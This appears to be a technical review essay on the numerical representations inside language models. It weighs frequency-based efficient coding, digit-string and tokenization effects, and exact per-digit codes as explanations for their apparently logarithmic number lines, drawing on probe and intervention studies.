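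Suppose a model stores each number s as a position φ(s) on a line that runs from 0 to 1, with the same amount of noise everywhere. Where φ rises steeply, neighbouring numbers are far apart and easy to distinguish, so the resolution at s is proportional to the slope φ′(s). The model cannot have a steep slope everywhere, because the whole line has to fit between 0 and 1:

∫ φ′(s) ds = 1.

Let p(s) be the frequency of s. Wu and colleagues assume that training rewards resolution in proportion to frequency, with diminishing returns, so that the ideal model maximises

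∫ p(s) · ln φ′(s) ds.

A little extra slope at s improves this total by p(s)/φ′(s) per unit. If that gain were higher at one number than at another, the model could do better by moving slope between them. At the optimum the gain must be equal everywhere, which makes φ′(s) proportional to p(s). Since both integrate to 1, they are equal, and

φ(s) = ∫ p(t) dt, taken from the smallest number up to s.

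A number's position on the line is the share of number mentions in the training text that are of that number or a smaller one. If half of those mentions are of 10 or less, 10 sits halfway along the line.

The shape of the scale now depends only on how quickly frequency falls as numbers get larger. If p(s) is proportional to 1/s, the integral is ln s, which gives Weber's law. If p(s) is proportional to s^(−a) for some other a, the integral is a power function with exponent 1 − a. Equal frequencies (a = 0) give even spacing. The frequency of number words falls steeply (a is near 2), so the exponent is about −1 and the gap between 1 and 2 takes up about half of the line. Number words should therefore be much more compressed than digits, if a model keeps separate lines for them. The early results of Shah and colleagues do not obviously fit this prediction, because their size-effect curve fitted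 digits better than words.

Wu and colleagues call the result a normative prediction, meaning it describes an ideal system, and say models follow it only partly. The assumptions are hard for a language model to meet, because developers train it to predict the next token, not to tell numbers apart, and its hidden states have thousands of dimensions. Cacioli notes that models lack the energy demands and limits on firing rates that make efficiency valuable in a brain, but suggests that numbers may still have to share limited space with everything else a model represents.

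### The predicted exponent and the fitted one

Cacioli's count allows a numerical check of the prediction, although neither Cacioli nor Wu and colleagues make one. With a = 0.773, the exponent should be 1 − 0.773, or about 0.23, but the exponent Cacioli fitted to the models' hidden states was about 0.01. The table shows how much wider the gap from 100 to 1,000 is than the gap from 1 to 10 under each exponent.

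| Scale | Exponent | Upper gap ÷ lower gap |
|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 1 | 100 |
| Efficient coding with Cacioli's count | 0.23 | 2.8 |
| Fitted to the models | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 1 |

Efficient coding correctly predicts the direction of the compression and most of its size, since 2.8 is far closer to 1 than to 100. But the models compress numbers more than efficient coding predicts from their frequencies. To match the fitted exponent, frequency would have to fall almost exactly as 1/s. An exponent of 0.23 would also depart somewhat from Weber's law, because the smallest noticeable difference would grow more slowly than the numbers, and the Weber fraction at 1,000 would be about a fifth of its value at 1.

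Cacioli considers the measured distribution close enough, arguing that any a between 0.5 and 1.5 gives approximately logarithmic compression. Under the formula above, that range is too wide, because a = 0.5 gives a square-root scale on which the upper gap is ten times as wide as the lower one.

The mismatch does not refute the frequency view, because both numbers are uncertain. OpenWebText is only a stand-in for the models' training data, and the count leaves out number words, whose frequency falls faster. The fitted exponent was 0.01 for all three instruction-tuned models, even though the curve fitted Qwen much less well than the others, which could mean the fitting procedure had reached a lower limit.

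The prediction also depends on what the system optimises. If it minimised average squared error instead, the best slope would be proportional to the cube root of p(s), and the exponent would be 1 − a/3, or about 0.74, which is much further from what Cacioli found. Predicting the shape of the line from how often numbers appear in text therefore requires an assumption about what training rewards, and this assumption is the least secure part of the argument.

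### Comparing models trained on different text

A more direct approach is to check whether models trained on different text have differently spaced number lines. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues did this in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* (2026), using four well-documented bodies of training text. They counted how often each integer from 0 to 10,000 appeared in each body of text and fitted a power law to the counts. For nine base models trained on these texts, they then reduced the hidden states for numbers to one dimension and estimated how compressed the resulting line was.

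Compression was weaker where frequency distributions were flatter, as efficient coding predicts. Awad and colleagues also found that models with less compressed number lines compared numbers more accurately, as measured by the probabilities they gave to the answers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) makes a link between text and geometry plausible, since it concludes that the strength of a model's linear representations contains information about its training data.

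The evidence is correlational, as Awad and colleagues say. Models trained on different text usually also differ in size, tokenizer and amount of training, and any of these could affect the spacing. A collection with a flatter distribution may also contain more code, tables or scientific writing, which use large numbers in different ways as well as more often. The nine models also cover only four frequency distributions. If the models' average compression were unrelated to their training text, it would still put the four texts in the predicted order one time in 24.

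### Similarity between years

Years are a good test case because their frequency does not simply fall with size. Writers mention 1990 more often than 1590, but also more often than 2390. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, about a million ratings per model. They compared the ratings with edit distance, with ordinary logarithmic distance, and with a logarithmic distance measured from a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, this last distance is

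d = | ln |R − i| − ln |R − j| |,

and for years on opposite sides the two logarithms are added. With R set to 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is 0.69, while 1615 and 1625, also ten years apart, are only 0.02 apart.

Distance from 2025 explained the ratings best in most models. Li and colleagues had chosen that year in advance, so they also looked for the point at which models rated neighbouring years as least similar. This point was fairly clear in five models: 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues describe it as a subjective reference point that the models establish spontaneously.

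Frequency offers a simpler explanation. If resolution follows frequency, the years that people write about most should be the furthest apart, with earlier and later years compressed. Resolution should be finest in the recent past, where the training text is densest, rather than at the present date. Most of the five estimates fit this. The future should also be more compressed than the past, because very little text mentions 2390. Models did rate pairs of future years as more similar than pairs of past years. Li and colleagues found the same crowding of future years in three embedding models and suggest that a lack of documented events causes it.

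However, raw frequency cannot be the whole explanation. When the prompt called the same figures "numbers" instead of "years", the ordinary logarithmic distance fitted best for most models, even though the prompt's wording does not change how often the string "1874" appears in the training text. The frequency view can explain this change only if the relevant frequency is how often 1874 occurs as a year, which already depends partly on context. Li and colleagues inferred the structure of the text from embedding models, not from counts of years, so the frequency explanation remains untested.

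There is also a rival explanation that relies on text statistics but not on frequency. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often two words i and j occur near each other, compared with what their separate frequencies would produce by chance. This is approximately

M = ln( P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ),

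where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words together. Dividing by P(i) and P(j) largely removes the effect of how common each word is. In Wikipedia, M for two years depends mainly on the time between them, and Karkada and colleagues prove that word embeddings will then arrange the years along a smooth curve. They found this curve for 1700 to 2020 both in word embeddings and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. In the word embeddings it has kinks around the two world wars, which dominate many articles.

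When Karkada and colleagues reset all co-occurrences between months to chance level, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" occur more with some months than with others. Numbers could also get their order from the other words they occur with. The theory does not by itself predict compression, because it assumes that the co-occurrence of two items depends on the difference between them. If the co-occurrence of two numbers depended on their ratio instead, the same mathematics would yield a logarithmic line without any effect of frequency.

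### A control with nouns

Because log frequency resembles a logarithmic number line, models might be encoding only how common each number is. Zhou, Fu and colleagues state in *FoNE* that the embeddings of number tokens mainly reflect their frequency in text. Cacioli tested whether frequency could explain the geometry of the hidden states by pairing the 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar probability. The log probabilities of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.89.

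If frequency produced the geometry, the nouns should have shown a similar gradient from common to rare, but they did not. The distances between nouns correlated at only 0.04 to 0.17 with differences in frequency, but at 0.41 to 0.66 with differences in meaning. This result is compatible with the claim about embeddings, because embeddings are only a model's starting point and later layers can add information about meaning.

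The control is evidence against the idea that hidden states mostly record frequency. It is much weaker evidence about efficient coding, which concerns how items are spaced along a shared scale, because the 26 assorted nouns have no such scale. Nouns also differ in meaning much more than numbers do, which could hide a modest effect of frequency. A better test would use numbers that are much more common than others of similar size. For example, 100 is close to 97 in size, but if frequency matters, its representation should be closer to those of smaller common numbers such as 20 than size alone would predict.

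### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued over a similar question. In 2016 Krajcsi and colleagues tested the idea that the size effect for digits comes from how often people see each digit. They used newly learned symbols so they could control how often each one appeared. The size effect depended mainly on the frequency of the symbols, not on the ratio of their values.

Tom Verguts, Wim Fias and Michaël Stevens proposed another explanation in 2005. They pointed out that people show a size effect when they compare numbers but not when they name them or judge whether they are odd or even, although these tasks appear to use the number line too. Their neural network had an evenly spaced number line with constant noise, and after training on all three tasks, it showed a size effect only in comparison. The effect came from how the network mapped numbers to responses, not from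 the number line.

A mapping to the response could explain why a language model makes more errors with large numbers, but not the compressed geometry that Cacioli found in neutral sentences, where the model had nothing to compare. The frequency of numbers in text could in principle explain both. It explains less well why the accuracy of Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model depended on the ratio, since that model was never exposed to the number frequencies of ordinary text.

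Krajcsi treats frequency as a reason to doubt that people compare digits on an analog number line. The same conclusion does not automatically follow for language models, because frequency could explain the spacing of a number line that the model really has. It would not settle whether the line represents size or whether the model uses it. In the efficient-coding derivation, the model already places numbers in order of size, and frequency only determines how far apart they are. Frequency would replace the number line as an explanation only if hidden states recorded how common a number is and nothing about its size.

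### Training on altered frequencies

The way to settle the matter is to train otherwise identical models on text in which researchers have changed the frequencies of numbers. Cacioli names this as the missing step. Two changes would be especially informative. One is to make large numbers as common as small ones while keeping each number in contexts that suit it. The other is to keep the frequencies and scramble the contexts. The possible explanations predict different results:

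| What shapes the geometry | Equal frequencies, contexts kept | Frequencies kept, contexts scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states record how common a number is | Order by size disappears | Compressed order remains |
| Efficient coding of size | Order remains, spacing becomes even | Order by size disappears |
| Contexts alone | Compressed order remains | Order by size disappears |

Researchers could equalise the number frequencies by selecting documents with many large numbers, but this would also change the topics. Artificial text would let them control frequency and context separately. Training a series of models on different frequency distributions would be better still, because efficient coding predicts a specific scale for each: an exponent of 1 for equal frequencies, an exponent of 0.5 for frequencies that fall as s^(−0.5), and a logarithmic scale for 1/s. If the fitted exponents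 rose as the frequencies became more equal but stayed lower than predicted, frequency would be only one of several causes.

*The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026) describes a small experiment that varied frequency directly, though not in a language model. Artificial agents learned to communicate how many items, from one to five, were in a set. In one condition, the number of training examples rose from 100 for one item to 700 for five, and in another this pattern was reversed. Efficient coding would suggest simpler messages for more frequent quantities, but the researchers found no clear relation between frequency and message complexity. This is weak evidence against the frequency view because the experiment used only five quantities and measured messages instead of internal distances.

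In the closest experiment with language models, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Convergent Evolution*) trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The tokenizer gave each number from 0 to 999 its own token. In one version of the text, they replaced every number with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers, which kept the frequencies but removed any connection between a number and its context.

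Fu and colleagues studied repeating patterns, not compression. Number embeddings typically fluctuate with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and these fluctuations remained almost unchanged after the random replacement. They also appear in the raw frequencies. But after the replacement, a probe could no longer read a number's last digit from its embedding. Its score fell from 85 to about 0, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the researchers instead moved whole sequences of numbers from one text to another, which preserved the relations between neighbouring numbers, the score was 29.

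For these repeating patterns, frequency alone produced a visible regularity but not the organisation that lets a probe sort numbers by their last digit. Compression may or may not behave the same way. Fu and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could measure the spacing of numbers in the version with random replacement. If the numbers still lie in compressed order there, frequency alone can produce the appearance of a number line.

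## The view that tokens and digit strings produce the effects

Language models learn about numbers mostly from written numerals, and decimal notation contains a lot of information about their size. Larger whole numbers have more digits, and numbers of similar value often begin with the same ones. On this view, models appear to have a compressed number line partly because they learn the written form of numerals.

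### How decimal notation imitates a logarithmic scale

The number of digits in a whole number n is

D(n) = ⌊log₁₀ n⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Digit count is therefore a coarse logarithm. It is 1 from 1 to 9, 2 from 10 to 99 and 3 from 100 to 999, so each step covers a range ten times as wide as the last.

A better fit for logarithmic than for linear spacing is not enough to establish a number line. A model that recorded only how many digits a number has would represent 1 and 9 identically, and the distance between two numbers would be the difference in their digit counts. For the 26 numbers that Cacioli used, the logarithmic formula would still fit those distances with an R² of 0.64, compared with 0.36 for the linear formula. Cacioli's best layers in Llama reached 0.83 to 0.88, so digit count alone cannot explain that result.

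Comparing numbers by their first digits can produce a pattern like Weber's law. Suppose a model compares two three-digit numbers by their first digits alone and guesses when these match. If one number is half the other, the first digits always differ and the model is always right. If the ratio is 14 to 15, about 65% of pairs share a first digit (assuming the smaller number is evenly distributed over its possible range), so the model is right about 68% of the time. Multiplying both numbers by ten makes their difference ten times larger but leaves their ratio and first digits unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. This is roughly what Weber's law predicts, but it requires no noisy representation of quantity.

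The model that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained without real text scored 97% and 68% at these two ratios. The match shows that a model could get these scores without a number line, but it does not prove that this model compares first digits. In their task with sums, the sum and the third number always had the same number of digits. Digit count therefore cannot explain why accuracy fell as the two numbers came closer, but leading digits might.

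The written form of a number can also cause plain mistakes. Dutulescu and colleagues mention models that judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, which is the correct order for software versions or book sections.

### Separating string from value

To find out whether a model goes by string or by value, researchers need numbers for which the two disagree. Edit distance is the usual measure of how much two strings differ. Here are the distances between 331, 231 and 357:

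| Pair | Edit distance | Absolute difference | Log difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 331 and 231 | 1 | 100 | 0.36 |
| 331 and 357 | 2 | 26 | 0.08 |
| 231 and 357 | 3 | 126 | 0.44 |

The string 331 is closer to 231 than to 357, because it differs from 231 in one digit and from 357 in two. But 357 is closer in value on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, since it is only 26 away and 231 is 100 away.

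Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues made use of such disagreements in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*. They asked six models to rate how similar two numbers are on a scale from 0 to 1: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They used every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 in both orders, about a million ratings per model. After averaging the two orders, they fitted

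s = α + β · s_edit + γ · s_log,

where s is the model's rating and s_edit and s_log are similarities calculated from edit distance and log distance.

Their log distance was not the plain difference between two logarithms but

d = 1 − e^(−|ln x − ln y|).

This simplifies to 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The researchers also added a tiny constant to each number, because 0 has no logarithm. The distance is 0.30 for 331 and 231 and 0.07 for 331 and 357, and it levels off near 1 for numbers of very different size. The regression tests whether ratings depend on the ratio between two numbers, which is slightly different from testing whether numbers are spaced logarithmically.

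Averaged over the six models, log distance and edit distance together explained 0.726 of the variance in the ratings. Log distance alone explained about 0.61 and edit distance alone about 0.21. Replacing log distance with the absolute difference lowered the combined figure to 0.567. Both versions included edit distance, so the string similarity it measures does not explain why log distance fit better than the absolute difference.

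Edit distance and log distance explain some of the same variance in the ratings, so there is no single correct share for each. String form, measured by edit distance, accounts for about 12% of the variance if the shared part is credited to log distance, and 21% if it is credited to edit distance. Value, measured by log distance, accounts for between 51% and 61%, depending on the same choice.

### Changing the context and the base

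If models treat a numeral partly as a number and partly as a string, the prompt should be able to shift the balance. Marjieh and colleagues repeated the test with each numeral inside int() or str(), which programmers use to mark something as a whole number or as text. These are the average shares of variance explained:

| Prompt | Both distances | Log alone | Edit alone | Gain from adding edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
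| Plain numerals | 0.726 | 0.608 | 0.214 | 0.118 |
| int() | 0.722 | 0.646 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
| str() | 0.621 | 0.411 | 0.310 | 0.210 |

The context shifted the ratings in the expected direction but did not eliminate either influence. Even with str(), log distance explained more than edit distance. When GPT-4o was asked how "close" two numbers were instead of how "similar", its ratings moved towards the int() pattern, but shared digits still influenced them.

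They also asked GPT-4o and the two Llama models to rate the same numbers written in base 4 and base 8. In base 4 each place is worth four times the place to its right, so 331 becomes 11023. Edit distance predicted the ratings in every base, and in two of the models it explained more variance relative to log distance than it had in base 10. For Llama-3.1-70b, the variance explained by edit distance rose from 0.11 in base 10 to 0.37 in base 4, while the variance explained by log distance fell from 0.78 to 0.34. For GPT-4o, the figure for edit distance rose from 0.36 to 0.43 and the figure for log distance fell from 0.43 to 0.30.

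One interpretation is that models rely more on the string when the value is harder to work out. But some of the fall for log distance may have another cause. If a model read the base 4 numeral 11023 as eleven thousand and twenty-three, its ratings could still follow the ratio of the misread values instead of the true ones. Base 4 numerals in this range also have up to five digits, so many of them need more than one token.

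### Hidden states and a practical decision

Ratings might reflect how a model interprets the word "similar" rather than how it represents numbers. The researchers therefore trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8b, one to predict the log distance between the two numbers in the prompt and one to predict the edit distance. Both probes used the hidden state from layer 25 of 32 at the end of the prompt, just before the rating. They trained the probes on 9,500 pairs and tested them on all 250,000 pairs of numbers below 500.

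The log probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with log distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The string probe's predictions correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with log distance. The two true distances correlate at 0.27, so each probe picked up more of the other measure than a perfect probe would. The two kinds of similarity are partly mixed in this hidden state, and value is easier to read from it than string form. However, the model is about to give its rating at that point, so the mixture may belong to the rating and not to either number on its own.

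To see whether string similarity affects decisions, the researchers gave the models a laboratory scenario. A user needs a compound at 785 parts per million, and the available test tubes contain 685 and 791. The correct tube always shared the target's first digit and differed in all the others. The wrong tube differed from the target only in its first digit, which was lower by 1. These are the error rates for three of the six models, averaged over the two orders of presentation:

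| Model | Three-digit numbers | Five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8b | 36.86% | 47.03% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |

Llama-3.1-8b made the most errors of the six models and GPT-4o the fewest. Errors increased with longer numbers, which fits the string explanation, because the wrong tube is always one change from the target, while the correct tube is two changes away for three-digit numbers and four for five-digit numbers. But guessing would produce 50% errors, so it is unclear whether Llama-3.1-8b preferred similar strings or was just uncertain. Five-digit numbers also take up more tokens and may simply be harder.

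GPT-4o's similarity ratings followed edit distance far more closely than Llama-3.1-70b's (0.36 against 0.11), yet GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong tube. The effect of string similarity on a model's ratings is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will confuse two quantities in a task where the quantity matters.

### What single-token numbers rule out

Splitting numerals into tokens creates two confounds. Longer numbers have more tokens, so token count, like digit count, rises with magnitude. Different numbers can also share tokens. In a model that reads one digit at a time, 331 and 231 both end with the token "1", so the hidden states that researchers usually examine start from the same embedding.

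Both problems disappear when every number in the range has its own token. Marjieh and colleagues chose the range 0 to 999 for this reason, and say that all six models have a single token for each of these numbers. That is doubtful for Mixtral, because Cacioli found that another model from the same developer, Mistral-7B, splits numbers into digits.

Shared digits can matter even when no tokens are shared, because a model can learn from text which digits a token stands for. Fu and colleagues trained a probe on GPT-2's embeddings for the 819 numbers below 1,000 that have a single token. It recovered the last digit with a score of 99.9 out of 100, while probes for the remainder after dividing by 3, 7 or 9 did no better than chance. The embeddings therefore reflect a number's decimal spelling.

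In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues trained models to add six-digit numbers. Models that received the numbers in three-digit chunks learned to encode the last digit, but models that received most numbers as single tokens did not. So the way a tokenizer splits long numbers can affect what a model learns about the digits inside each token. But a shared last digit disrupts a number line instead of imitating one, because it brings 331 closer to both 231 and 901, regardless of their size.

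### Cacioli's controls

The first of Cacioli's two controls for written form compared how well log magnitude and digit count explain the distances between hidden states. Pairs of numbers with different digit counts were further apart than pairs with the same count, by more than 0.8 standard deviations in most layers. But log magnitude explained 55 to 63% of the variance in the distances, while digit count explained 8 to 15%. These are partial R² values, which normally measure how much each factor explains of the variation the other leaves unexplained. The results are good evidence that the geometry reflects much more than digit count.

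The second control kept only the numbers that are single tokens, and the fit changed by just 0.006. Cacioli concludes that tokenization is not the cause, but this test is weak because it removed only one of the 26 numbers in Llama-3 and could not apply to Mistral, which uses several tokens for every number. The better evidence is that the two models had nearly the same geometry despite tokenizing numbers differently.

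Neither control deals with edit distance, shared first digits or trailing zeros, and Cacioli's numbers are mostly round ones above 10. Cacioli also planned to compare numerals with number words, such as "47" with "forty-seven", but did not run that test. It would have been a strong test because the two forms share no characters.

Another of Cacioli's checks supports the string view by showing that wording influenced the hidden states for measurements more than quantity did. The hidden states were less similar for the same duration or distance in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, than for different amounts in the same unit.

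In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) found a similar weakness in 24 embedding models, which turn text into a single vector for uses such as search. Given three measurements, the models identified which of two was closer to the third only 68% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. Opitz and Michail examined two models in detail, and both placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. In 19 of the 24 models, similarity followed the overlap between strings more than the closeness of the values. A probe that reweighted the entries of the vectors barely helped.

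Embedding models learn to place similar texts close together, so they may be more sensitive to wording than models that generate text. Li and colleagues used three of them to infer how training text organises years, which is one piece of evidence for the frequency view. Edit distance alone explained 53 to 54% of the variance in those models' distances between years, more than ordinary log distance did. The distances may therefore reflect the digits in a year as much as how people write about it.

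### Steps at 10 and 100

If digit count shapes the geometry, there should be a jump wherever the number of digits changes. Cacioli's follow-up study, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested this with the numbers 4 to 20 in six models, comparing a smooth logarithmic scale with one that adds a fixed step at a boundary. The scale with a step at 10 fit better in all of the layers chosen for the main test, but it had no advantage in early or late layers. Crossing from one digit to two explained 5 to 27% of the variance on top of log distance, depending on the model. The gap between 9 and 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average gap between other neighbours, whereas a smooth logarithmic scale would make it only about 1.05 times that average.

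There was a jump between 9 and 10 but none at 15. Made-up words such as "glorp", which the prompt placed in a fixed order, showed almost no jump at the position matching 9 and 10. This suggests that the written form of the numbers is the main cause. The jump doesn't require a difference in token count, because Llama-3 showed it despite using one token each for 9 and 10.

At 100, the step improved the fit 4 to 13 times as much as at 10. Cacioli attributes this partly to a larger change in characters and tokens. But the biggest increase was in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which also encodes 99 and 100 as one token each. A simpler explanation is the test range. The numbers around 100 ran from 70 to 130, a log distance of 0.62, while those around 10 ran from 4 to 20, a log distance of 1.61. A step of the same size would improve the fit more over the shorter range.

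The steps also affected the models' answers. In four of the five instruction-tuned models, the gap between the scores for the two possible answers was wider for pairs that crossed a boundary than for pairs at the same log distance that did not. Hinrichs, Yurko and Hu (1981), cited in the study, found that people's response times for comparing two-digit numbers also jump at multiples of ten, so sensitivity to digits does not in itself distinguish models from people.

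### What string form cannot explain

The clearest counterexample to this view comes from the oldest evidence, the tests by Shah and colleagues on the numbers 1 to 9. All 36 pairs of these numbers have the same digit count and the same edit distance, and each number was a single token in the models tested. String form therefore predicts no distance effect among them, but every model showed a strong one.

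Digit count is also constant in the ratings that Li and colleagues collected for the numbers 1525 to 2524. Two small models failed the task. In each of the other ten, log distance alone explained more of the variance (50 to 79%) than edit distance did (21 to 53%). This shows that the models respond to value as well as to length and shared digits. It is not good evidence of compression, because a logarithmic scale is nearly linear over such a narrow range.

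Agreement between notations that look as different as 580 and 5.8 × 10² is also hard to explain on the string view. Yuchi and colleagues trained a single probe on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation, and on artificial prompts it predicted log magnitude with an R² above 0.998. However, the exponent indicates the digit count, and the researchers warn that such high accuracy is possible only because the probe overfits to very specific prompt formats. On text from scientific papers, R² was 0.51. Wu and colleagues found neurons in three model families that responded similarly to digits and number words, a comparison that does not involve exponents.

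String form therefore explains more for some numbers and tasks than for others. It explains nothing about the order of the digits 1 to 9. Over the range 0 to 999, string form as measured by edit distance accounts for roughly an eighth to a fifth of the variance in similarity ratings. This probably understates its share, because edit distance treats every digit alike even though the first is especially important. Close to 100, the change in digit count can matter more than the difference in value. In comparisons of longer numbers, string form could produce most of the ratio effect, because a rule based on first digits gives similar accuracy. Tests with strings that do not name quantities, like the letter sequences that *Number Representations in LLMs* used as a control, could help narrow the estimate. String form might also have a deeper influence if models store each digit separately, as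 *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) proposes.

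## The view that models store exact values and only look compressed

A noisy logarithmic number line would be adequate for rough comparisons but poor for exact arithmetic, which language models often do well. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that Llama 3 8B got 0.24% of additions wrong with numbers below 500, and 0.01% of subtractions with numbers below 1,000. On a logarithmic line, 803 and 804 are 0.0012 apart, about 560 times closer together than 1 and 2. With human-like noise, Dehaene's formula gives a 50.2% chance of correctly picking 804 as the larger number. Models must therefore have more precise information about numbers than such a line provides. On this view, the exact code is the real representation, and compression appears only when researchers fit curves to the distances between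 hidden states.

### What the linear probes predicted

For *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) wrote 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each number length from 2 to 10 digits. They trained linear probes to recover the numbers from the hidden states of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Because the values covered such a wide range, the probes predicted log₂ x instead of x for numerical stability. "Linearly" in the title means that a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries yields this logarithm. It does not mean that the numbers are evenly spaced, though other researchers often cite the result as evidence against logarithmic spacing.

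Cacioli says the study by Zhu and colleagues found that linear targets worked better than logarithmic ones, but the study used the logarithm throughout. Kadlčík and colleagues describe the probe correctly. On their description, the study agrees with the evidence for a compressed number line.

The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms at every layer. This is a weak test on this dataset, because a probe that detected only the number of digits would reach an R² of about 0.99 if the numbers of each length are evenly spread. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions clustered by length. They followed the true values closely by layer 10 and became noisier again in late layers.

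A stricter measure is how often a probe came within 1% of the true value. This happened less than half the time at every layer, and most often in the middle layers. A more flexible, non-linear probe was no better. Zhu and colleagues considered that the models might encode numbers imprecisely, or that they might encode them precisely but in a form the probes could not read.

One of their interventions supports the second explanation. They used activation patching, which replaces part of a hidden state and observes how the output changes. Mistral-7B first computed 5678 + 1234 = 6912. They then replaced the hidden state at one digit of 5678 with the state from the same position in 9999:

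| Digit replaced | Model's answer | Sum it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

A probe can recover a number's approximate value from the hidden state at its last digit. But transplanting that state from 9999 changed only the 8 to a 9. In this example, Mistral added the separate digits and did not use that approximate value. However, Mistral uses a separate token for each digit, so the other three digits were still available at their own positions.

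A second intervention shows that the magnitude direction can also influence the size of an answer. Zhu and colleagues shifted the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and at each new token, along the direction that a probe associated with larger answers. When they did this in layers 14 to 19, Mistral gave a larger answer 73% of the time. The effect was crude. In one example, the answer changed from 6455 to 12515. This does not show that the direction determines the exact digits.

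### Digits on circles

Levy and Geva proposed that models encode each decimal digit separately, as a point on a circle. For a digit t, the point is

circle(t) = ( cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10) ).

The ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart on a circle, so 9 is next to both 8 and 0. This suits addition, where 9 + 1 gives 0 and a carry. A three-digit number needs three circles, each in its own two dimensions of the hidden state.

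Levy and Geva trained probes to find these circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and testing on the other 200. From the fourth layer on, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. The same method in other bases rarely exceeded 20%, although base 5 did somewhat better. When they placed the whole value on a single circle, accuracy was below 1%.

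The code partly carries over to number words. Without further training, the Llama probes recovered the values of up to 68.6% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty".

Llama's mistakes also look more like slips in single digits than like noise on a number line. When it added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in one digit of the answer, often not the last. When it compared two numbers that differed in only one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if that was the units digit, 3% if it was the tens and 8% if it was the hundreds. Weber's law predicts that differences in the hundreds digit are by far the easiest to judge.

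To test whether the model uses the circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to it modulo 10. Moving the tens digit of 375, for example, should give 325. They asked the model to add 0 to the number. It gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. Shifting the hidden state along a magnitude direction hit an exact target less than 1% of the time, but a coarse magnitude direction would rarely hit an exact target even if the model used it. Levy and Geva say the model may also represent the same number in other ways besides its digits.

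They also suggest why a model might store numbers as digits. If 120 were stored as a single value, 1% noise might turn it into 121. The same relative noise in each digit would be too small to turn one digit into another, so the model could still recover 120 exactly.

### Waves in the embeddings

Kadlčík and colleagues looked for a related code in models' embeddings, before any layer has processed them. They tested Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which have a single token for every number from 0 to 999. As the number increases, the entries of its embedding rise and fall in waves. A wave that repeats every ten numbers carries information about the last digit. A wave that repeats every 100 numbers moves slightly with each number, unlike a tens-digit circle, which stays still for ten numbers and then jumps.

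Their probe compares an embedding x with a list s(n) of sines and cosines for each candidate number n:

score(n) = ( W_out · s(n) ) · ( W_in · x ).

The researchers fit the matrices W_in and W_out to some of the numbers, and the probe picks the n with the highest score. Because the waves continue regularly, the probe can identify numbers it was not fitted to. It did so almost perfectly in most models, but its accuracy was zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings. Probes that predicted the value or its logarithm did worse than this one.

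This result is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' findings, although Kadlčík and colleagues take it to contradict them. Kadlčík's team rounded each probe's prediction to the nearest whole number and counted only exact matches. To identify 900 this way, a logarithmic probe must be accurate to about 0.06%. Failing that test is evidence that the logarithm does not carry the exact value, but the embeddings could still have a logarithmic ordering.

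OLMo 2 32B is an exception. It shows little wave structure, and the wave probe did poorly on it, yet it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so accurate arithmetic does not require regular waves in the embeddings. The waves may still help. The probe misread four numbers in Llama 3 1B, and when the researchers adjusted the embeddings of those numbers to fit the wave pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

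### Whether models converge on the same code

A follow-up by Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that the embeddings of eight models shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. An improved wave probe also worked on hidden states from ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Its accuracy was above 90% in most cases tested, and the main exceptions were in the first and last layers. A probe fitted to one layer usually worked on others.

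The researchers also corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors by steering hidden states towards the wave pattern for the right answer. This confirms that the pattern can affect the output, but they had to supply the right answer.

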